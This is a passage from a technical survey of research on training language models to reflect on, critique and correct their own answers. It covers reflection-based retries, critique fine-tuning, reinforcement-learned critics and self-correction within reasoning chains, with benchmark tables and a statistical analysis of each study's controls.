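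*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) also reports better first attempts. Its method rewards each reflection more the sooner the retry succeeds. The improvement is less surprising because the method also trains the agent's actions.

### Did the reflection help, or just the second try?

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the next attempt without a reflection. Suppose it has a 40% chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance of solving another 50. Its first attempts solve 20 of the 100. That leaves 30 unsolved problems that it is able to solve, so retrying without a reflection solves another 12 and brings the total to 32. If retrying with a reflection brings the total to 36, the reflection added four. Comparing 36 with the 20 solved on the first attempt would overstate the reflection's contribution as 16.

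Bensal and colleagues report no retries without a reflection, so their results don't show whether the reflection itself helps. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.7% to 38.0% on Countdown after reflecting and trying again. If all the puzzles were equally hard for it, a second independent try without reflection would have brought it to 1 − 0.683², or 53.4%. The puzzles surely differ in difficulty, so the real figure for such a retry lies between 31.7% and 53.4%. Compared with that retry, the reflection may therefore have raised the score by as much as 6.3 points or lowered it by as much as 15.4.

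Luck does less harm during training, as in LaMer, because it averages out over many samples. It slows training without changing its direction. However, GRPO compares reflections only with one another, so training can favor the least harmful reflection even when the model would do better without one, as with Quiet-STaR's thoughts.

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for Reflexion, without training the models. Agents had up to six attempts at each task and stopped when they succeeded. They carried reflections forward in one condition and nothing in the other. Both conditions shared the first attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks, and on WebShop.

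| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 8 to 25 points). GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with reflections on both sets. Two newer methods that keep written lessons also did better than plain retries in some settings and worse in others.

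The clearest case of gains from luck rather than reflection is on HotpotQA, where Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five attempts at each of 100 questions. Accuracy rose from 36% to 49% with reflections and to 50% without them.

On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks when it retried with reflections and 74.6% with plain retries. It solved 15 tasks with reflections that it missed with plain retries, and 13 the other way around. Bai and colleagues argue that a mistaken diagnosis can keep an agent on the wrong approach when a fresh start would have led it to another. The agent scored highest, at 81.3%, when reflections were withheld at random before a quarter of the retries, although the lead over plain retries could be due to chance.

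Other studies have included similar controls. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that saw failed tests but wrote no reflection did no better than the baseline on 50 hard programming problems. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* included an agent that was told only that its answer was wrong. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more relevant because its control model was also trained. That model received the record of its first attempt and a generic request to retry instead of a reflection. On FrozenLake, a grid game, it learned more slowly and finished with a lower reward than the model trained with reflections.

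In *R³L* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's retries on ALFWorld initially earned about the same average reward as its first attempts, but later in training they earned up to 60% more. An advantage due to luck would have appeared from the start, so the rise suggests that the model learned to write better reflections or use them better.

### Advice that has to work on new tasks

A reflection that records where an object was hidden helps only when the agent retries the same task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* trains a reflector to write advice for tasks the agent hasn't seen. The reflector and the actor both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but only the reflector is trained. The actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks, then the reflector reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the actor's system prompt. During training, the actor repeats the same batch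 with the new prompt, and its average success is the reflector's reward. After training, the actor moves on to a new batch instead, carrying over only the prompt.

The reflectors were trained on some kinds of task and tested on others. On ALFWorld chores that involve cooling an object, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with its initial instructions. With batches of five, an untrained reflector raised this to 38.8% and a trained one to 48.0%. No training task involved cooling, but the trained reflector inferred from the failures that the actor should look for a fridge. Across ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of grid games, the trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

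Every test task is new to the actor, so a lucky retry can't inflate these scores, but picking the best instructions can. Each run produces ten versions of the instructions, and the reported score is the best version's score on the same tasks used to select it. If ten versions each gave a 30% chance of success on each of 40 tasks, the best would score about 41% on average. Both reflectors benefit from this selection but the initial instructions don't, so the fair comparison is between the two reflectors.

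The paper also reports that the instructions kept improving beyond the four rounds used in training. Between 32.5% and 55% of the best versions came after the fourth round. But six of the ten rounds come after the fourth, so about 60% of the best versions would come from those rounds if every round were equally likely to produce the best one.

Transfer between benchmarks was unreliable. On ALFWorld, a reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five beat the untrained reflector on four of six kinds of chore, but one trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six. This is probably because small batches of hard tasks often contain no successes, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

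### Reflections scored by a judge

No program can check a long research report, so *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses another model, Gemini-3-Flash, to score the reflections. The agent being trained has 8 billion parameters, searches the web and writes reports. After eight attempts at a question, the agent's model writes eight reflections on one of them, chosen at random. Gemini-3-Flash receives the attempt's score and grades each reflection, giving 40% of the weight to an accurate diagnosis, 30% to specific advice, and 30% to balance and usefulness on other questions.

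GRPO trains the shared weights on all eight scores, and the best reflection goes into a bank. The agent's prompt for a new question includes the stored reflections on the two most similar questions. If a question is repeated, the prompt includes the reflection on the earlier attempt.

The reward doesn't depend on a retry, so luck in the retry doesn't affect it. But it measures only how useful the judge expects a reflection to be, so a reflection can score well without leading to a better report.

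Li and colleagues compared four 600-step training runs that started from the same model. Adding reflection training to ordinary RL raised the average score on four report-writing benchmarks, even though the agent saw no reflections at test time. As in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, the benefit appeared in first attempts. The runs with reflection training also included stored reflections in the training prompts and extra updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding reflections.

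In a separate test on 100 questions, stored reflections improved the reports of the fully trained agent but not those of the agent trained with ordinary RL, which had never seen reflections in its prompt during training. The fully trained agent may therefore have learned to use reflections, whether or not it had learned to write better ones.

### Searching for better instructions

*Meta-TTL* optimizes the instructions for GPT-5, which writes advice for the actor, Gemini-3-Flash. After each episode, GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites the actor's system prompt. An outer search proposes new instructions for GPT-5 and keeps them if they improve results on a set of validation tasks. The actor's prompt carries over between episodes of one task, and GPT-5 uses the same instructions for every task.

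The score for K episodes gives more weight to later ones:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{K}k},$$

where J_k is the reward in episode k and J_max is the highest possible reward. As with ORBIT's third-episode success rates, extra tries alone don't raise this score. The study includes an agent that merely repeats the task, and another that gets advice from GPT-5 under the original instructions.

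| Tasks | No advice | Reflexion | Original instructions | Searched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text games used in the search | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.215 | 0.396 |
| New text games | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Familiar websites, new tasks | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| New websites | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Customer service in a new industry | 0.272 | 0.525 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

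On the new text games, advice under the original instructions added 0.058 to the score, and the search added another 0.128. In customer service, most of the gain came from having advice at all.

A further test on the text games replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller advice writer, and compared the search with RL. On the new games, the actor scored 0.228 without advice and only 0.168 with the small model's advice. RL with GRPO raised the score with advice to 0.174, and the search raised it to 0.232 with less than a fifth as many runs. The search therefore only brought the actor back to about its score without advice.

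## Critique fine-tuning and training models as critics

A critique, unlike a reflection, doesn't have to lead to another attempt at the task, and a stronger model can write one for any existing answer. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write such critiques. After training, the models answer questions without writing critiques, and they do so more accurately than models trained to imitate good solutions.

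### How the training works

Each example in critique fine-tuning (CFT) contains a question x, an answer y that may have errors in it, and a critique c by a stronger teacher model. The trained model reads the question and answer and learns to write the critique:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(c\mid x,y)\right].$$

This is ordinary SFT, with the flawed answer in the prompt and the critique as the target.

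In one published example, the question is how mitosis, a form of cell division, keeps organisms alive. The answer in the prompt correctly lists growth, tissue repair and the replacement of old cells, but wrongly adds that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The target text is a critique by GPT-4o that accepts the correct points, explains that meiosis, a different process, produces eggs and sperm, and concludes that the answer is wrong.

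### The January 2025 results

Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two thirds mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer. They fine-tuned models on these critiques and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same models on three sets of 50,000 answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

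| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| CFT | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

CFT beat the best imitation baseline on all three models, by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and MATH is also one of the six benchmarks. Without MATH, the leads are 2.1, 9.0 and 6.6 points, so this choice doesn't explain the result. The lead varied by benchmark. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 16.6 points on Minerva-Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, but only 0.9 on GSM8K.

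Further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied one factor at a time. Using critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the average from 57.1% to 52.0%. With critiques about as short as ordinary SFT answers, the average was 55.2%, so longer training texts don't account for the lead over SFT. When GPT-4o critiqued answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, the average was 55.1%, slightly lower than with the WebInstruct answers.

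That last result contrasts with the correction experiments in earlier sections, where training on another model's mistakes or on old mistakes often carried over poorly. If CFT worked by teaching a model to spot its own errors, the model's own answers should have been the better training material.

### A near tie with reinforcement learning

Wang, Yue and Chen also compared CFT with SimpleRL, an open replication of DeepSeek-R1's training that started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On five benchmarks, SimpleRL averaged 50.9% and CFT 50.2%. One more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, would raise the average by about as much as that gap. Training took 1,152 GPU-hours for SimpleRL and eight for CFT.

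The eight hours cover only the final fine-tuning, not the computation GPT-4o needed to write 50,000 critiques or GPT-4o's own training. SimpleRL also used some distillation, but a version without it, which learned only from problems with checkable answers, still averaged 48.9%. CFT can improve a model with little training compute when a stronger model is available to critique its training data. The comparison doesn't show that critiques can replace RL when there is no stronger model.

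### How much comes from the teacher

GPT-4o wrote all the text that the critique fine-tuning (CFT) models learned to produce, so CFT is a form of distillation. The baseline trained on GPT-4o's own answers shows how much a model gains from the same teacher on the same questions without critiques. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on GPT-4o's answers raised the average score by 12.6 points, about two thirds of the 19.3-point gain from training on its critiques. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the answers gave about half the gain that the critiques did, and on Qwen2.5-7B they lowered the average slightly.

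Teacher quality matters, because switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by 5.1 points. But training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques still gave a slightly higher score than training on GPT-4o's answers (52.0% against 50.4%), so the form of the training text matters too.

CFT may outperform SFT partly by avoiding damage that imitation does to the model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.4% of GSM8K before training, 77.4% after SFT on GPT-4o's answers, and 88.8% after CFT. GPT-4o's answers are unlikely to have taught the model bad arithmetic, so learning to copy their style more likely disturbed the way it already solved problems. CFT never trains the model to write ordinary solutions, so it may leave that approach intact. Consistent with this, mixing 50,000 good solutions from another dataset into the CFT data lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.8%, and training on those solutions after CFT lowered it to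 51.6%.

A follow-up experiment suggests that CFT mostly brings out ability the model already has. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models on critiques of solutions to a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Ten models wrote 100 solutions, seven teacher models critiqued each one, and 600 of these critiques made up the training set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks rose from 27.3% to 42.2%, compared with 40.2% for RL on one problem and 22.9% for SFT on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem. The researchers chose checkpoints using a separate set of MATH problems, which avoids the overlap in the original study.

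A more careful evaluation by other researchers puts the untrained model at 32.2%, which would reduce the gain from 14.9 to 10.0 points. Even so, training on critiques of one problem worked nearly as well as training on the full dataset. On the five benchmarks that both studies used, it brought the model to an average of 47.7%, compared with 50.3% for critiques of 50,000 answers. The comparison is loose because the teachers differed, but one sail problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability the model already had. Wang, Nie and colleagues also report mixed results on models that already reasoned well, which have less unused ability to bring out.

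The critiques don't even have to be right. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found faults in about 20%, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Some critiques missed errors, and others rejected sound answers. The sail study filtered its critiques, but the one it prints as an example accepts a wind speed of 12 miles per hour, when the correct speed is about 12.7. The critique confirms the wrong answer by miscalculating 1728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27.

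### Critiques without a stronger teacher

Two studies of agents measure the value of critiques separately from that of a teacher's answers. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compared training on corrected actions with a method that also trains the agent to predict written critiques of its own mistakes. Adding the critiques improved results in all eight settings, by 8.4% on average. Training on critiques, but never on the corrected action for a criticized turn, consistently beat training on the corrections alone. A critique can still reveal the right action, so this doesn't rule out distillation, but the explanation evidently adds something to the correction.

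Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, removed the teacher. Their agent attempts a programming task, writes an explanation of what happened, and trains only on that explanation. The prompts for later attempts don't include the explanation, so any benefit has to come from the updated weights. After 20 updates, Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, up from 44.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates and took much longer to train. The agent did equally well when it wrote its explanations without seeing the final verdict on its program, though it could still see the results of tests it had run itself.

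Light and colleagues also argue that the method can work even when the model initially fails every attempt. They trained on individual tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64, and the success rate on two of them reached 1.75% and 3.29%. These rates are too low to show much. If the original model already had a 1.75% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail all 64 about a third of the time. With a 3.29% chance, it would do so about an eighth of the time.

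### Self-critique made the answers worse

Wang, Yue and Chen tested in two ways whether their CFT model, trained on 50,000 critiques, could check its own work well. In the one-prompt version, the model used a single response to solve the problem, critique its solution and correct any error it found. In the two-step version, it critiqued its solution in a separate prompt and started again if the verdict was "incorrect", for up to eight attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

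| Temperature | MATH, direct | MATH, one prompt | MATH, two steps | Minerva, direct | Minerva, one prompt | Minerva, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | – | – | 42.3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

Self-critique did worse than answering directly in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The two exceptions, both on Minerva-Math at the highest temperature, were gains of half a point or less. Every self-critique score was also below the model's score for a single answer at zero temperature.

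The two-step result is especially unfavorable because even a poor judge should have helped. The published prompt for a new attempt contains only the question, so each retry is a fresh solution. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability a, accepts right solutions with probability s and accepts wrong ones with probability f. If it keeps trying until it accepts a solution, the chance that this solution is right is

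$$\frac{as}{as+(1-a)f},$$

which is higher than a whenever s is greater than f. A judge that decided at random would leave accuracy unchanged. The losses were small enough to be partly noise, but the verdicts seem to have carried almost no useful information.

One problem shows both kinds of mistake. Chandra has four bowls and four glasses in matching colors, and the question is how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible. In one run, the model answered 1, and its critique approved the answer. In another, the model correctly answered 16, and its critique accepted the multiplication but rejected the solution.

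Wang, Yue and Chen dropped self-critique from their final method. Critique fine-tuning improves a model's first attempt but, on their evidence, doesn't make the model a usable critic of its own answers. Training on critiques is not enough to teach a model to correct its answers if nothing in the training depends on whether a critique leads to a better answer.

### Self-critique fine-tuning of reasoning models

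Self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT), which Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, adds that dependence. It is for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The model solves a problem and then writes a critique that ends in its own final answer. The method keeps the critique only if that final answer is correct, whether or not the model's first answer was. The model then trains on its own retained critiques, with the same loss as in CFT.

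This method applies STaR's filter to a text that contains a second attempt. In one published example, the first solution finds that the areas of two triangles are in the ratio 4 to 5, but multiplies 20 by 4/5 and gets 16. The critique works through the same calculation, gets 25, and only then notes the disagreement, so the model has solved the problem again more than it has searched for the mistake.

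SCFT modestly improved first attempts. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, while training on the same amount of the model's own correct solutions raised it to 59.1%. The gain was 1.7 points for the 14B model and only 0.5 for the 1.5B model. Training the 7B model on short critiques from the original CFT data lowered its AIME 2024 score from 55.6% to 44.8%, probably because the model no longer reasoned at length.

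Wang, Song and colleagues also measured correction directly on AIME 2024. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote the first answers and got seven of the 30 problems right. Versions of the 7B reasoning model then critiqued and corrected those answers. The last column gives each version's accuracy at solving the problems without seeing a first answer.

| Training of the critic | Right after correction, of 30 | Repaired | Spoiled | Solving alone |
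|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (20.0%) | 1 | 2 | 55.6% |
| SCFT | 10 (33.3%) | 4 | 1 | 60.2% |
| SCFT, then RL | 15 (50.0%) | 9 | 1 | 63.1% |
| Critiques by DeepSeek-R1 | 12 (40.0%) | 6 | 1 | 60.2% |

After SCFT, one round of correction raised accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3%, a net gain of only three problems. A weaker model wrote the answers being corrected, so this is not self-correction. The critic would have done far better by ignoring those answers, because it solves about 60% of the problems alone. Reading a wrong solution apparently led it to accept or repeat errors it wouldn't have made itself.

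The RL stage narrows this gap. It rewards correct answers and again uses a stronger outside model, this time for scoring instead of writing. GPT-4o scores the model's reflections from 0 to 10, with at most 2 for a reflection that misjudges the step before it. On a smaller model, training with either reward alone gave an AIME 2024 accuracy of about 42% to 44%, while training with both gave close to 49%.

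*Double-Checker* (2025) trained reasoning models on examples containing a solution, a critique of it and, if the solution was wrong, a new solution. At inference, the model critiques and revises its answer until it judges the answer correct.

### Rewarding a critique when the revision succeeds

RL can train a critic by having another model use its critique to revise an answer, then rewarding the critic if the revised answer is correct. This resembles the rewards for reflections after failed tasks, except that the critic isn't told whether the first answer was wrong, so it has to judge the answer as well as give advice.

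*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programming with a method called CTRL. The critic and the model that writes the programs both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only the critic is trained. It first learns from critiques written with access to test results, which the researchers remove from the prompt, as STaR removes its hint. GRPO then compares several critiques of the same program and rewards those whose revisions pass every test. In use, the critic gets no test results. The table gives percentages of all problems on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks.

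| Critic | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, before RL | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained, five rounds | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Compared with the critic before RL, the trained critic raised the share of programs repaired and cut the share broken by more than two thirds. It brought accuracy to 11.76% without seeing the test results, matching an untrained critic that could see them.

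In the two-state model from the section on prompting, CTRL has a recovery rate of 5.1% (4.73/92.12) and a harm rate of 10.8% (0.85/7.88). These rates give a limiting accuracy of about 32%, compared with 10% for the untrained critic. If they stayed constant, accuracy would reach 22% after five rounds. The measured accuracy is only 16.24%, as would be expected if the first round fixed the easiest programs.

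CTRL's critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger coding model, raising its CodeContests score from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision and 25.45% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored lower after one revision with CTRL's critic (33.39%) than after one with the untrained critic (35.36%).

### Why success alone is a poor reward for critics

A critic can earn this reward without learning to judge answers. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments with three rewards that depended only on the revision or on both attempts. Rewarding a correct revision made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. Rewarding the difference between the two attempts' scores did the same. This is expected, because subtracting the score of an already fixed answer has no average effect on training, as with SCoRe's bonus.

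The remaining reward gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, which made the critic too aggressive. A hypothetical example shows how one reward can make the critic approve too readily and the other can make it object too readily. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and objecting leads to a revision that repairs a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 30% of the time. If every correct revision earns 1, objecting changes the expected reward by 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the critic should approve. If keeping a right answer earns only 0.2, the change is 0.10 − 0.03 = +0.07, so the critic should object. Neither reward gives the critic an incentive to determine whether the answer is right.

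Critique-RL therefore begins by rewarding the critic only for its verdict, giving it 1 if it correctly judges whether the answer is right. A second stage rewards correct revisions, with a smaller reward for the verdict and a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to its first-stage behavior. The model that answers and revises stays fixed throughout. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

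| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| SFT | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The advantage over CTRL is mostly on MATH and GSM8K. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it is less than one percentage point. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%, and leaving out the second lowered it to 45.9%. Training the verdict first therefore helps, but the revision reward contributes more.

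A critique, like a reflection, can contain a full solution, so some of the gain may come from the critic getting better at mathematics. The main results don't include an answering model trained with the same RL, which would show how much splitting the work into two roles adds. Xi and colleagues do compare their method with extra sampling on MATH, where a vote over K rounds of answer, critique and revision was more accurate than a vote over 3K independent answers.

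### One model in all three roles

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, train a single model to answer, critique and correct. To reduce the effect of luck, they sample several corrections after each critique and reward the critique with the fraction that are correct, so a critique gets 0.75 if three of four corrections are right. They reward the first answer and the final correction separately, and subtract 1 from the reward of any critique that fails hand-written checks for invented content.

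They chose fresh samples because of an experiment with three rounds of fine-tuning on stored critiques. The third-round version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% when it critiqued solutions from the second round, but 24.8% when it critiqued its own solutions. Kumar and colleagues had found the same mismatch in correction training. In this experiment, though, the third-round model's remaining mistakes may also have been harder to catch.

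After correction, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL averaged 78.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for repeated fine-tuning on critiques and 73.9% for the researchers' version of SCoRe. The RL training also rewards first answers, so these final scores don't show how much the critiques contribute.

Several newer methods change who writes the critique or what it earns:

- *ReCrit* (2026) gives a model supportive, neutral or opposing comments at random and rewards each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers separately. This distinguishes a model that repairs an error from one that was right all along, and a model that gives up a right answer from one that never had it.
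- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model critique a stronger one's answers. The stronger model with the critique in its prompt then acts as the teacher in self-distillation, so it needs no critique in use.
- *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. It rewards advice that a particular model can act on, and updates the critic as that model improves.

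### Critics for human reviewers

A critic can also help a person decide whether an answer is right. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings to point out problems in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while finding about as many real bugs.

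A critic's invented errors matter most when real errors are rare. If ten of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones, it flags 26 programs, but only eight of them have a bug. A reviewer who trusts every flag wastes most of their effort on sound programs, but learning to ignore the flags means losing the benefit of the critic.

Recent critics still make both kinds of mistake. Critique-RL's verdicts on MATH were wrong about 15% of the time, even after training to make them more accurate. On the JudgeBench benchmark, CTRL's critic picked the better of two GPT-4o responses 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

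People checking a critique don't always catch the errors that the critic missed. Wang, Yue and Chen print examples of faulty critiques, including one that approves a wrong solution to the equation 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0. Their correction is also wrong, because it keeps an earlier error in the solution, which gives 4ac as 238 instead of 192.64. The correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The original solution's answer has −5 in place of −25 but is otherwise the same.

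## Correction within a single chain of reasoning

The training methods described so far separate an answer from its correction, for example with a new prompt, a new episode or a written critique. Reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI's o1 in 2024, often correct themselves without this separation. They write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in it they check steps, drop an approach or try another.

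A passage can look like a correction without correcting anything. Suppose a model has written that 192 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. If it continues "Wait, 7 × 27 is 189, so the remainder is 3", it has corrected an error. If it had first written 3, the same check would have confirmed a right answer. After writing 1, it might instead continue "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, the remainder is 1", which leaves the error in place. Counting words like "wait" can't distinguish these cases, so the useful experiments track what happens to the answer.

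### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek applied RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, without any fine-tuning on examples. A system prompt told the model to put its reasoning in a set format. DeepSeek used GRPO with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, none of which depended on whether the model had corrected anything. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a program could check the answers by matching them or running code.

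During training, the responses grew longer and more accurate. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively".

The reward can produce this behavior because GRPO gives every token in a chain the same advantage. Suppose the model writes eight chains for the remainder problem. Four are right throughout. The other four contain the false remainder 1, but in one of them the model goes back and corrects it to 3. Five of the eight chains receive a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.625. The corrected chain has an advantage of +0.375, and the three with uncorrected errors each have −0.625. The update reinforces every token in the corrected chain, including the mistake. But the mistake also appears in the three failed chains, so it becomes less likely overall. The correction becomes more likely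 because it appears only in a successful chain.

This reward avoids SCoRe's incentive to get the first attempt wrong, since a chain that corrects an error gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. But it doesn't discourage pointless checks unless the trainer penalizes length, because a chain that confirms its answer five times gets the same reward as one that stops.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To build R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then alternated between RL and SFT. R1 may have learned some of its checking by imitation, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what outcome rewards can do alone. But length, accuracy and reconsideration all rose together during R1-Zero's training, which doesn't show that reconsidering caused the better scores.

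### Recovering from inserted errors

RL can only reinforce text that a model sometimes writes, so DeepSeek-V3-Base must have gone back over its work at least occasionally before RL, or started to early in training. It is harder to determine how well a model can correct errors before this kind of RL.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by planting errors in unfinished solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B then changed something in them, such as a decimal point, an operation or a key phrase. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In a second condition, every model continued from one shared set of altered openings, which a different model had written. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

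| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in another's | MATH, no error | MATH, error in own opening | MATH, error in another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
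| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. R1 lost very little accuracy, but the two large ordinary models also recovered on about two fifths of the GSM8K problems. In one case, the planted error gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay. Llama 3.3 calculated with that figure, then wrote that the problem said 1.2 and started the step again.

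A model's habit of checking its own reasoning can be fragile. QwQ recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when it had written the opening itself, but on only 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't start its usual self-checking when the opening was in an unfamiliar style.

Planted errors of this kind may be easier to notice than natural ones, because some contradict the question and most are unlike anything the model would have written. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this. They conclude that RL amplifies an ability that strong models already have, and the results support this for models without special reasoning training. However, those models had already gone through some post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

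### The same error from the model and from a user

*Self-Correction Bench*, which found the average blind spot of 64.5% described earlier, offers a clue about where the ability comes from. The blind spot is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when an error is its own instead of a user's:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

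A value of 1 means that the model never corrects an error in its own text, even though it can correct the same error when a user makes it. The errors came from wrong answers to trivial questions, GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had introduced a mistake, and faulty solutions that language models had written on their own.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an ordinary model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, solved 88.9% of the altered GSM8K problems when the error was the user's and 91.6% when the error was its own. The 8B version had almost no blind spot on the naturally faulty solutions, but on the trivial questions it recovered from 90.6% of the user's errors and only 46.2% of its own.

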